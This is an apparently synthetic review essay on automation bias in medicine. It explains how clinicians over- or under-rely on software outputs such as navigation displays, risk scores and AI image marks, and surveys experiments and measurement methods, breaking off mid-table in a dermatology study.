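# Automation bias in clinical decisions: surgeons, machine outputs and the patient's right to health protection

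## What automation bias means in medicine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output and to discount evidence that contradicts it. The concept comes from aviation research of the 1990s. It matters in medicine because clinicians now get much of their information, and some of their conclusions, from software. A clinician who defers to a wrong result can harm a patient they would have treated correctly without the software.

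Suppose a surgeon is removing diseased tissue from a patient's sinuses, close to the thin bone that separates the nose from the brain. She is using image-guided navigation, which shows the position of her instrument's tip on the patient's scans. Half an hour ago someone knocked the reference marker that lines up the scans with the patient's head, and since then the screen has shown the tip about three millimetres from its true position. The tissue in front of her looks wrong for the place shown on the screen. She hesitates, but when she looks back at the screen she sees a comfortable margin of bone, so she carries on and the instrument goes through the bone.

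The displayed position is a machine output, meaning anything software gives a clinician to act on, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a marked image. The surgeon made a commission error, meaning she did the wrong thing because she followed the output. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the system sounds an alarm whenever the tip comes near bone that the surgeon marked before the operation. If the system miscalculates the tip's position, the alarm may not sound when it should, and she may take the silence to mean that she is safe.

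Both terms come from the psychologist Linda Skitka and her collaborators. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, defines commission errors to include both following a machine without checking it against other information and following it despite having contrary information. The surgeon in the case made the second kind of error, since she saw that the tissue looked wrong.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The surgeon over-relied. If the fright led her to distrust an accurate screen the following week and leave diseased tissue behind, she would be under-relying, and that patient would be worse off too. Good outcomes require avoiding both, as *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) points out. Novices tend to over-rely because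 they are worse at spotting errors, while experts may under-rely.

An observer can count cases of over-reliance, and automation bias is one explanation for them. A clinician who carefully checks a wrong output, finds nothing against it and follows it has over-relied in the strict sense, but she has shown no bias. Counting how often clinicians follow wrong outputs therefore measures automation bias only if they had some way to tell that the outputs were wrong.

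Complacency is another explanation. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes it as the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones. It lists automation bias separately, as over-reliance that grows under time pressure and heavy workload. A complacent surgeon would have stopped testing the display by touching the instrument to a known landmark, because the last two hundred tests had come out fine, and she might never have had a doubt to overrule. Automation bias instead means giving too little weight to evidence other than the machine's output. The two overlap in practice, since an omission error can come from either, and usage of the terms varies. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), for example, treat complacency largely as a consequence of automation bias.

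### From the cockpit to the clinic

Airlines and regulators automated flight systems to reduce human error. Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that automation also created new kinds of error, and one of their experiments shows this pattern.

Eighty undergraduates performed a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

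On the six events where the aid gave no prompt, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, against 0.18 for students without it. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. By subtraction, aided students gave about eleven more correct responses than unaided students on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed.

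The students were not pilots and no lives were at stake, so the error rates do not carry over to a hospital. The more useful finding is that an aid can improve average performance and still cause errors that its users would not have made alone. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 or 82% when it was 94%, yet they followed it against instruments that they knew to be perfect. Telling people that a machine is fallible was evidently not enough to make them check it.

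Around the same time, other researchers described the opposite failure. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces the clinical debate to a 1997 analysis by Parasuraman and Riley, who distinguished misuse of automation, which includes over-reliance, from disuse.

Both problems appeared in medicine with decision support, software that advises a clinician who still makes the decision. Early systems applied fixed rules, such as checking a prescription for dangerous drug interactions or raising an alert when a value crossed a threshold. According to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of thirty years of research, frequent and unspecific alerts can cause alert fatigue and low trust, which can lead directly to under-reliance. The same kind of software can also cause over-reliance. In the *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* experiment, correct decision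 support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect decision support increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants who had no decision support. These were omission errors like those Skitka had found, and most of the missed prescribing errors were serious.

### The outputs clinicians now receive

Older instruments mostly supplied data. A laboratory analyser reports a potassium level, and the doctor works out what it means. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) observes that current systems supply interpretations, suggestions and risk estimates, which enter the clinician's deliberation directly.

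Alerts are still common, but clinicians now see risk scores as well. A sepsis model, for example, uses a patient's records to estimate the chance that an infection is turning into a life-threatening reaction. Such scores can look more reliable than they are. Sánchez cites an independent test of one sepsis model already used in hospitals, which scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. Surgeons face the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* gives the example of a probability displayed to two decimal places, which may seem more certain than the data justify.

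Another large group consists of marked images, in which software highlights a suspicious area on a mammogram or a possible polyp on live colonoscopy video. These tools can help a good deal. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients that Sánchez reviews, computer-aided detection raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

Language models produce advice in prose. A doctor can describe a patient and get back a list of possible diagnoses with reasons, or ask for a draft message to the patient. The answer reads as a finished argument. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* suggests that this fluency makes clinicians more likely to accept the answer uncritically, because it reduces the effort they put into forming an alternative.

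In the operating theatre, navigation systems display an instrument's position. Some robotic systems steady or limit a surgeon's movements, while others carry out defined steps under supervision. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of clinical robots, warns against giving such a machine a single autonomy label. It distinguishes between what the robot can sense and do, what its AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who sets the goals and can override the system.

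Finally, some systems reach a result with no clinician involved. Sánchez describes a trial of software that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. Among 900 people with diabetes, the software detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, with no specialist reviewing the images at the point of care.

The number of these products is growing quickly. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to the end of 2025, 331 of them in 2025 alone. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of authorisations from 2023 to 2025, down from a peak of 85.5% from 2020 to 2022. The count is a poor guide to what clinicians use, because hospitals may never adopt an authorised device and the FDA regulates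 only some health-care AI as medical devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains.

### Four functions a machine can take over

An alert and a surgical robot are very different machines, but they can be compared by which part of the human's work each one does. In a model from engineering psychology, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided that work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Within one system, a designer can automate each function to a different degree, from not at all to fully.

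*AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* works through a simple example, checking a newly admitted patient's medicines. The task involves collecting the patient's drug records (gathering), finding discrepancies between them (analysing), deciding what to do about each one (choosing) and updating the medication list (acting). Software could collect the records and leave the rest to a pharmacist, or it could do nearly all of the work.

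The kinds of system described above fall on the model roughly as follows. The placements are approximate, since products within a group differ.

| Kind of system | Function mainly automated | What remains for the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical navigation | Gathering and analysing | Judging whether the display is right; deciding where to cut; cutting |
| Risk score | Analysing | Deciding whether the number warrants treatment |
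| Prescribing alert | Analysing, and choosing if it proposes a change | Keeping, changing or cancelling the order |
| Marked image | Choosing, since a mark is already a provisional verdict | Confirming or dismissing the mark; searching the unmarked areas |
| Language-model advice | Analysing and choosing | Accepting, revising or rejecting the advice |
| Robotic assistance | Acting, to very different degrees | Setting the goal; approving risky steps; taking over |
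| Autonomous screening | Analysing and choosing | Treating the patients whom the system refers |

Manzey, Strauss and colleagues (2009) presented a more specialised scheme for surgery in *Automation in surgery*. They merged gathering and analysing information into one function, which left three, and classified each by whether the surgeon, the machine or both together mainly perform it. This gave six categories of assistance system, each with a different degree of automation.

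Automation can be dangerous even when it only supplies information. In the sinus operation, navigation automated only the early functions, and the surgeon chose and acted entirely for herself, but the information was wrong and the error affected every later step. A clinician who receives a finished decision has done less of the reasoning that might have exposed a mistake, which is one reason to expect more danger as automation moves from gathering information towards acting. But a displayed position looks like a fact about the patient, while a recommended treatment looks like advice, so the displayed position may be less likely to prompt a second opinion.

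A clinician's formal control over the decision is also a weak guide. Legal writing often sorts medical AI by that control. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, for example, separates assisting systems, whose suggestions a health professional can accept or reject, from partially automated systems, which make the decision but ask for human input in certain instances, and from fully automated ones. Most devices formally leave the clinician in charge, or at least involved. Of 104 devices that the FDA approved between May 2021 and April 2023, 52% required the user to confirm or approve the output, according to *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025). Another 27% supplied information on their own, and 21% supplied a decision. These figures describe intended use and don't measure how carefully users check an output before confirming it.

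Janhonen and colleagues use the term "decision substitution" for cases where a vendor sells a tool as decision support, but busy clinicians adopt its recommendations with little or no assessment of their own. Under their demanding test, a tool has replaced the clinician's decision, whatever its label, if nobody could assess the factors behind a recommendation in a reasonable clinical time and so genuinely adopt it as valid. In one of their examples, a discharge planning algorithm might judge a patient who cannot manage stairs fit to go home with physiotherapy, because its data don't show that the patient lives in a walk-up building. A nurse could find this out in a minute by asking the patient.

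The test may be too strict. Doctors rely every day on laboratory results they could not reproduce, and few would say that the analyser had replaced their judgement. Surgeons likewise use navigation because it shows them things they cannot see, and one who refused to depend on it would lose that benefit. Reliance is therefore not a fault in itself. But AHRQ describes the clinician's role as changing from decision-maker to reviewer of AI output, and a reviewer protects the patient only by actually checking that output. The patient usually cannot tell whether this was done, but has a right to protection of health under European and international treaties. Two questions follow. The first, mostly for psychology and medicine, is when reliance on a machine displaces a clinician's judgement. The second, mostly for law, is what the patient is owed when it does.

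## How deference to a machine output arises and how it is measured

Suppose a pathologist has to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. The laboratory needs the figure because direct DNA sequencing can miss a mutation in a sample with fewer than 25% tumour cells. She estimates 20%. Software analysing the same image gives 40%. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work, so she looks again, writes down 30% and sends the sample for sequencing.

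If the true figure was 20%, the machine output changed the pathologist's answer from right to wrong, even though she never fully accepted it. She made an estimate, received the output, decided against a proper check and then combined the two numbers. Different pressures act at each step, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### The clinician's own estimate

Clinicians have less reason to defend their own answer when they doubt it, so they may be more likely to accept a machine's. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, reviewed 74 studies from health care, aviation and other fields, several of which support this. In three multitasking experiments, greater confidence in one's own decisions was associated with less reliance on the machine. Dreiseitl and Binder found that physicians were more likely to accept a system's advice when they were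 less sure of their own diagnosis. These findings don't establish that confidence itself protects against automation bias, because doctors tend to be confident about easy cases, where wrong outputs are also easier to spot.

Experience also affects deference, but not always in the same direction. Most of the evidence in Goddard's review suggests that experienced physicians rely less on decision support and recognise more of its mistakes. But in one experiment older participants made more errors with a medication system, and in another, familiarity with a particular system made people worse at monitoring it. Clinical experience and familiarity with a system may therefore have opposite effects.

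Findings in newer studies differ on who benefits. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography experiment, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points across all participants and by 13.0 among students, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study of collapsed lungs, cites other research in which junior readers had both the largest gains and the largest losses. In its own data, however, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases, so experts can also gain a lot. Experience does not fully protect against wrong output either. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, even very experienced radiologists did much worse when given deliberately wrong suggestions.

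### The arrival of the output

The way software presents wrong advice can change how much influence it has. Berner and colleagues, whose experiment Goddard reviews, found that clinicians were more likely to follow incorrect advice when it was displayed prominently. Sarter's aviation research suggests that displaying instructions is riskier than displaying information about current conditions. Both results are plausible, but each rests on very few experiments.

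A system's past reliability also affects how clinicians receive its output. A very reliable system encourages complacency, whereas an obviously poor one can keep people alert. One paper in Goddard's review put the threshold at about 70% reliability, below which performance suffers or people stop using the aid. Very little of this evidence is medical. Goddard found that health-care studies rarely stated how reliable their decision support was, so it is hard to say how clinicians' deference changes as a system improves.

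Trust is the best-studied of these influences, and Goddard thinks it may be the strongest. But how much people say they trust a machine is a poor predictor of what they will do. Students in Skitka's study, for example, followed an aid that they rated as less reliable than it was.

### Whether to check

Checking takes time, and the more accurate the machine, the more time a clinician spends checking for each error she finds. Suppose a check takes three minutes and the output is wrong once in fifty cases. A clinician who checks every case spends an average of 150 minutes per error found, even if her checks catch every error. Skipping some checks may be sensible if the errors are minor, but reckless if they could kill someone.

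Some outputs are much harder to check than others. A doctor can look up a drug interaction in a reference, but a pathologist who doubts a cell percentage has to count cells. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 papers, six of them from health care, and rated how demanding it was to verify the automation in each task. They found automation bias even in single tasks, typically diagnostic ones where verification was difficult, contrary to the prevailing view that it occurs only when people do several things at once. Few of the papers tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition, so the review shows a pattern across rather uneven studies but does not measure the effect of difficulty.

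More direct evidence comes from a prescribing experiment in which participants could consult drug references. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) found that fewer participants opened the relevant references when they had incorrect decision support than when they had none. The software's presence therefore reduced checking, as the theory requires. Participants who spent a smaller share of their time viewing references also made more omission and commission errors, but this is a correlation, because participants chose how much to check.

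Evidence is mixed for the usual explanation that people defer to the machine because they are overloaded. Lyell and colleagues report that participants who made omission errors had a lower cognitive load than those who avoided them. Those who made the errors may have had a lower load because they left the work to the software. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks increased automation bias. Experiments on time pressure also conflict, with some finding greater dependence on automation and others less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. This fits the evidence better than a general rule that busy clinicians defer more.

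### Combining the two answers

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far someone moved towards the output:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (output − first estimate)

The pathologist raised her estimate from 20% to 30% after seeing the machine's output of 40%. She moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the output, so her weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the output, and 1 means that she adopted it. A weight of 0.5 is reasonable if an adviser is independent of her and about as accurate as she is, since it amounts to averaging the two estimates. It shows bias only if the adviser's output warranted a lower weight.

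In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied this task with 28 pathology professionals, most of whom had over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the tumour cell percentage in 20 images, then estimated the same images again at least two weeks later with a working AI system. The system's predictions were highly accurate for about half of the images and substantially off for the rest. In each round, the participants judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown.

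The AI helped on average. Without a countdown, the typical estimate was 13.6 percentage points from the truth when participants worked alone and 11.7 with the AI. With a countdown, the figures were 15.3 and 12.2. Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring, in which seeing a number pulls later estimates toward it. Their statistical model predicted each final estimate from the participant's first estimate and the AI's prediction. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The pull was weaker but still present when the AI's advice was poor.

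More experienced participants relied on the AI somewhat less. So did those who had been more confident when working alone, though this effect was small and only borderline significant. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. The AI also raised average confidence from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale, so a clinician's confidence after seeing an output is a bad guide to whether she needs to check it.

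The weight of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence, because there was no control condition in which pathologists repeated the task without AI. A pathologist who misjudges an image the first time will often come closer to the truth on a second look. If the AI's prediction is also near the truth, she will seem to have moved towards the AI even if she would have given the same second answer without it.

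### Counting the errors

Many clinical answers are either right or wrong. For these, the most direct measure of deference is the negative consultation, in which a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. An experimenter records the clinician's answer before and after the output is shown. In Goddard's experiment, for example, general practitioners wrote a prescription, saw advice that was wrong in six of 20 scenarios, and could then revise what they had prescribed.

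The measure leaves out clinicians who were already wrong before they saw the output, even if the output may have confirmed their error. It also misses clinicians who would have found the right answer on their own but saw the output before forming a view, as happens with many systems in practice.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of the 25% threshold. Among 560 estimates made with AI, they found 38 negative consultations (about 7%), where wrong AI advice led a participant to abandon a right answer, and 29 positive ones, where correct advice led a participant to fix a wrong answer. The AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average, even though participants who crossed the threshold to agree with it more often ended up wrong than right. Some of the 38 negative changes would presumably have happened without the AI, since people who estimate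 the same image twice don't always give the same answer.

Time pressure did not change the count, which was 19 out of 280 both with and without the countdown. The errors were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 points from the truth, compared with 19.4 without it. That difference is only suggestive because the cases were few and varied widely.

Goddard found four earlier studies with comparable counts of cases that changed from right to wrong, ranging from 6% in Friedman's experiment to 11% in McKibbon's. In Friedman's, 12% of cases changed for the better, so the software did more good than harm. In Westbrook's, the share of correct answers from clinicians rose from 29% to 50%, even though 7% of cases changed from right to wrong.

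Similar rates may describe very different behaviour, because they are calculated over all cases, including those where a negative consultation was impossible. Suppose clinicians are initially right in 80% of 1,000 cases, whether or not the machine is right, and 70 cases end as negative consultations, a reported rate of 7%. If the machine is wrong in 10% of cases, there are 80 cases where the clinician is initially right and the machine is wrong, and clinicians gave up the right answer in 88% of them. If the machine is wrong in 40% of cases, there are 320 such cases, and clinicians gave up the right answer in 22% of them.

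A controlled comparison avoids the problem by giving wrong advice to one group and none to another, then dividing the first group's error rate by the second's. The most widely repeated number in the field, a 26% increase in wrong decisions with erroneous advice, comes from this risk ratio. It was reported in *Automation bias*, a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), although Rosbach and colleagues credit it to a later review by Lyell and Coiera. Goddard's thesis sets out the calculation, which pools four experiments led by Hillson, Tsai, Southern and Sowan.

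| Experiment | Task | Wrong with erroneous advice | Wrong without it | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson 1995 | Reading heart tracings | 55 of 63 | 40 of 57 | 1.24 (1.02–1.51) |
| Tsai 2003 | Reading heart tracings | 93 of 180 | 78 of 180 | 1.19 (0.96–1.48) |
| Southern 2009 | Reading heart tracings | 45 of 112 | 25 of 98 | 1.57 (1.05–2.37) |
| Sowan 2006 | Finding errors in drug infusions | 38 of 72 | 29 of 72 | 1.31 (0.92–1.87) |
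| Pooled | | 231 of 427 | 172 of 407 | 1.26 (1.11–1.44) |

The 26% is a relative increase. Participants were wrong 54% of the time with erroneous advice and 42% of the time without advice, which is about 12 extra wrong decisions for every 100 pieces of wrong advice. The high error rate without advice shows that these were hard cases, and the ratio might well be different for easy ones. Two of the four experiments have intervals that include 1, meaning no effect, although the pooled interval does not. Three of the experiments tested electrocardiogram reading, and the fourth compared computer-generated drug orders with handwritten ones, a task quite different from weighing a diagnosis. The pooled result is good evidence that wrong advice causes errors, but weak evidence about how many errors a modern AI system will cause in another specialty.

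Some recent work uses "over-reliance" even more loosely. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared an OpenAI model that could use tools, such as a literature search, with the same model without tools. For 315 cases from examinations and similar sources, three physicians ranked the answers of these two models and an older one by how willing they would be to adopt them. Over-reliance meant ranking a wrong answer first, and aversion meant ranking a right answer second or third. For the model with tools, over-reliance occurred for 23.9% of wrong answers and aversion for 4.6% of right ones. For the model without tools, the figures were 27.4% and 52.9%.

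These percentages do not measure how often physicians would have acted wrongly, because physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong, and nobody recorded what they would have decided alone. The large gap in aversion is also hard to interpret, because a right answer counted as rejected if the physician preferred another right answer. The comparison does suggest that physicians prefer reasoning with visible searches and citations, and that this preference does not prevent them from ranking wrong answers first.

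### When a fallible aid still improves decisions

Whether an aid that sometimes misleads people is worth having depends on how often it is right and on what clinicians do in each case. Let *a* be the share of outputs that are right, *c* the clinician's accuracy when the output is right, and *w* her accuracy when it is wrong. Her overall accuracy *A* is then:

A = a·c + (1 − a)·w

For example, a clinician might be right 80% of the time on her own, 92% of the time when the aid's output is right and 45% when it is wrong. If 90% of outputs are right, her accuracy with the aid is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.873, so the aid helps. If only 60% are right, her accuracy falls to 0.732, and she would do better without it. Her accuracy with the aid, *A*, equals her unaided accuracy when the proportion of correct outputs, *a*, is (0.80 − 0.45) ÷ (0.92 − 0.45), or about 0.745.

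As in Skitka's flying task, the aid reduces errors overall but increases them when its output is wrong. With an aid that is 90% reliable, the clinician makes 127 errors among 1,000 patients, compared with 200 without it. The aid prevents 108 errors among the 900 patients who receive a correct output, but among the 100 who receive a wrong one, she makes 55 errors instead of 20.

The break-even point depends heavily on *w*. If wrong advice raised her error rate by only 26%, as in the pooled experiments, her errors on wrong outputs would rise from 20% to about 25%, and the aid would break even if it were right 30% of the time.

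The calculation assumes that her unaided accuracy is 80% whether the output is right or wrong. Often the two rates will differ, since an image that software misreads may also be hard for a pathologist. Suppose her unaided accuracy is only 60% on the cases the machine gets wrong, and still 80% on the others. A wrong output then lowers her accuracy by 15 points instead of 35, and the break-even point falls to about 0.56. If the machine instead fails on cases that clinicians find easy, the break-even point rises.

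This is a problem for studies that report only the two aided figures. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a 2026 study, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Automation bias may explain some of that gap, but some may also arise because the software failed on children who were harder to diagnose. The radiography experiment is more informative because it measured the same people before and after feedback. Its gain of 13.4 points and loss of 4.8 imply a break-even reliability of about 26% for all participants, while the students' figures imply about 42%.

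Reliability and deference are not independent, because clinicians who learn that an aid is usually right may check it less, which lowers *w*. The formula also counts every error equally, although a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy are very different harms.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Clinicians can also fail by giving a good output too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the readings with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

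The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their probability estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy. The AI's predictions made readings more accurate when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been uncertain, but worsened the readings of those who had been confident that no abnormality was present.

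Someone who combines evidence correctly should not do worse on average for having more of it. To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of how people update their beliefs. It works with odds, so that a 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4. The strength of the AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the AI is to give this output for a patient with the condition than for one without it. The model is then:

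log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own evidence)

If *b* and *d* are both 1 and the likelihood ratio is correct, this is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when *b* is smaller than *d*, meaning the radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to her own evidence, and automation bias when *b* is larger.

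The likelihood ratio also has to allow for what the radiologist already knows. Her assessment and the AI's are based on the same X-ray, so if both are influenced by the same shadow on the lung, the AI's output partly repeats evidence she has already counted. Treating that output as entirely new evidence is a separate mistake, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect.

A hypothetical example shows how the two mistakes interact. A radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease. The AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 6 by itself, but only 2 given what she has already seen in the image, so the correct final probability is 33%. If she gives the AI half its proper weight (*b* = 0.5) but allows for the overlap, she moves in the right direction but only reaches 26%. If she gives it full weight and ignores the overlap, she reaches 60%. If she makes both mistakes, they partly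 cancel and she ends at 38%. This is close to the correct figure, but if her threshold for ordering a follow-up scan is 35%, she will order one that the evidence does not justify.

In the version of the model that best fitted the data, radiologists both gave the AI's output too little weight and counted the same evidence twice. Underweighting alone could not explain why the AI made some decisions worse. A radiologist who only underweights the output adjusts her judgement less than she should, so whenever she does change a decision, a perfect reasoner would have changed it too. Counting the same evidence twice can make her adjust too much.

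This finding conflicts less with the pathology study than it seems to. How much weight advice deserves depends on how good the adviser is. Rosbach's participants gave nearly half the weight to an AI that was substantially off on about half of the images, while Agarwal's gave too little to an AI that outperformed most of them. A clinician can also give a machine too little weight on average and still accept some of its errors. For both reasons, the average weight given to machine advice does not show whether a profession defers too much.

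The mistakes radiologists make when combining an AI's prediction with their own evidence affect who should decide a case. Agarwal and colleagues compared three arrangements: the AI alone, the radiologist alone, and the radiologist with the AI's prediction. They weighed the cost of diagnostic errors against the cost of the radiologist's time and treated the AI's prediction as free. If radiologists combined evidence perfectly, the best arrangement would leave the cases where the AI was confident to the AI and give the rest to radiologists who could see its prediction. Given the mistakes radiologists actually made, the best arrangement sent most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who had not seen its prediction.

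The exact division should not carry over to current systems. The AI in the experiment was an academic model from 2019 that was given only the X-ray. A model that also used the patient's history would leave the radiologist with less to add. The result also depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if radiologists learned to combine the two sources correctly, it would be best to give many more cases to a radiologist working with the AI.

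## What clinicians do when the output is wrong

The radiologists in Agarwal's study gave the AI too little weight on average, but an average can hide what happens to patients when the AI is wrong. Researchers usually study those cases by mixing wrong outputs with correct ones and recording how clinicians respond to the wrong ones. The results vary widely. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists correctly rated only a fifth of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. In another, dermatologists kept about six in seven of their correct answers after the AI contradicted them.

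### Wrong and missing marks on images

Radiologists had this problem before current AI. Older computer-aided detection software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and several studies found that introducing it could make radiologists perform worse (Imaging Technology News, 2023).

Software can also mislead by leaving a cancer unmarked. Sánchez reviews a study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers looked less often and for less time at cases where the AI had missed a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. These omission errors therefore seem to come at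 least partly from a shorter search, and not only from readers seeing a lesion and deferring to the software. Ten readers is a small sample, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But the same people read the same images both ways, which was true of few of the other experiments.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and grade each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. An AI system appeared to suggest a grade for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the grades themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

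| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Readers' experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, but almost none when it was right. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for the most experienced.

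A reader who copied every suggestion would have graded 70% of the 40 test mammograms correctly. If the averages in the table apply to those 40, inexperienced readers graded about 62% correctly and very experienced readers about 71%. The inexperienced readers did worse than they would have by copying every suggestion because they followed most of the wrong suggestions and did not follow a fifth of the right ones.

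Sánchez calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, but Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they had not compared these readings with readings made without AI. Some of the gap may therefore reflect harder cases, as in the autism study, although difficulty alone is unlikely to explain 60 points.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) did include a baseline. It also studied a different kind of error, in which a model is systematically wrong because it has learned a shortcut. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each was given descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.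 They saw two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. By the accuracy formula given earlier, about four in five predictions would have to come from the standard model for clinicians to be as accurate as they were without AI.

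Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. For a biased model, the map could highlight something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as an elderly patient's low bone density. Biased models still lowered the diagnostic accuracy of clinicians who saw the maps by 9.1 percentage points. This was 2.3 points less than the drop without maps, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the maps may have helped modestly or not at all.

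Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of them did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. It also quotes an editorial in which Khera and colleagues expected the ordinary time pressures of clinical work to make such errors worse. That is plausible, though the evidence on time pressure is mixed.

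### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) found much less deference. They showed 24 sets of skin lesion images to 223 dermatologists, who had 15 years of experience on average. The dermatologists placed each lesion on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", saw where the AI placed it, and could then move their own slider. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate, and made it misclassify five of the 24 lesions.

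| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 (99.8%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (85.6%) |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10.0%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 (0.5%) |

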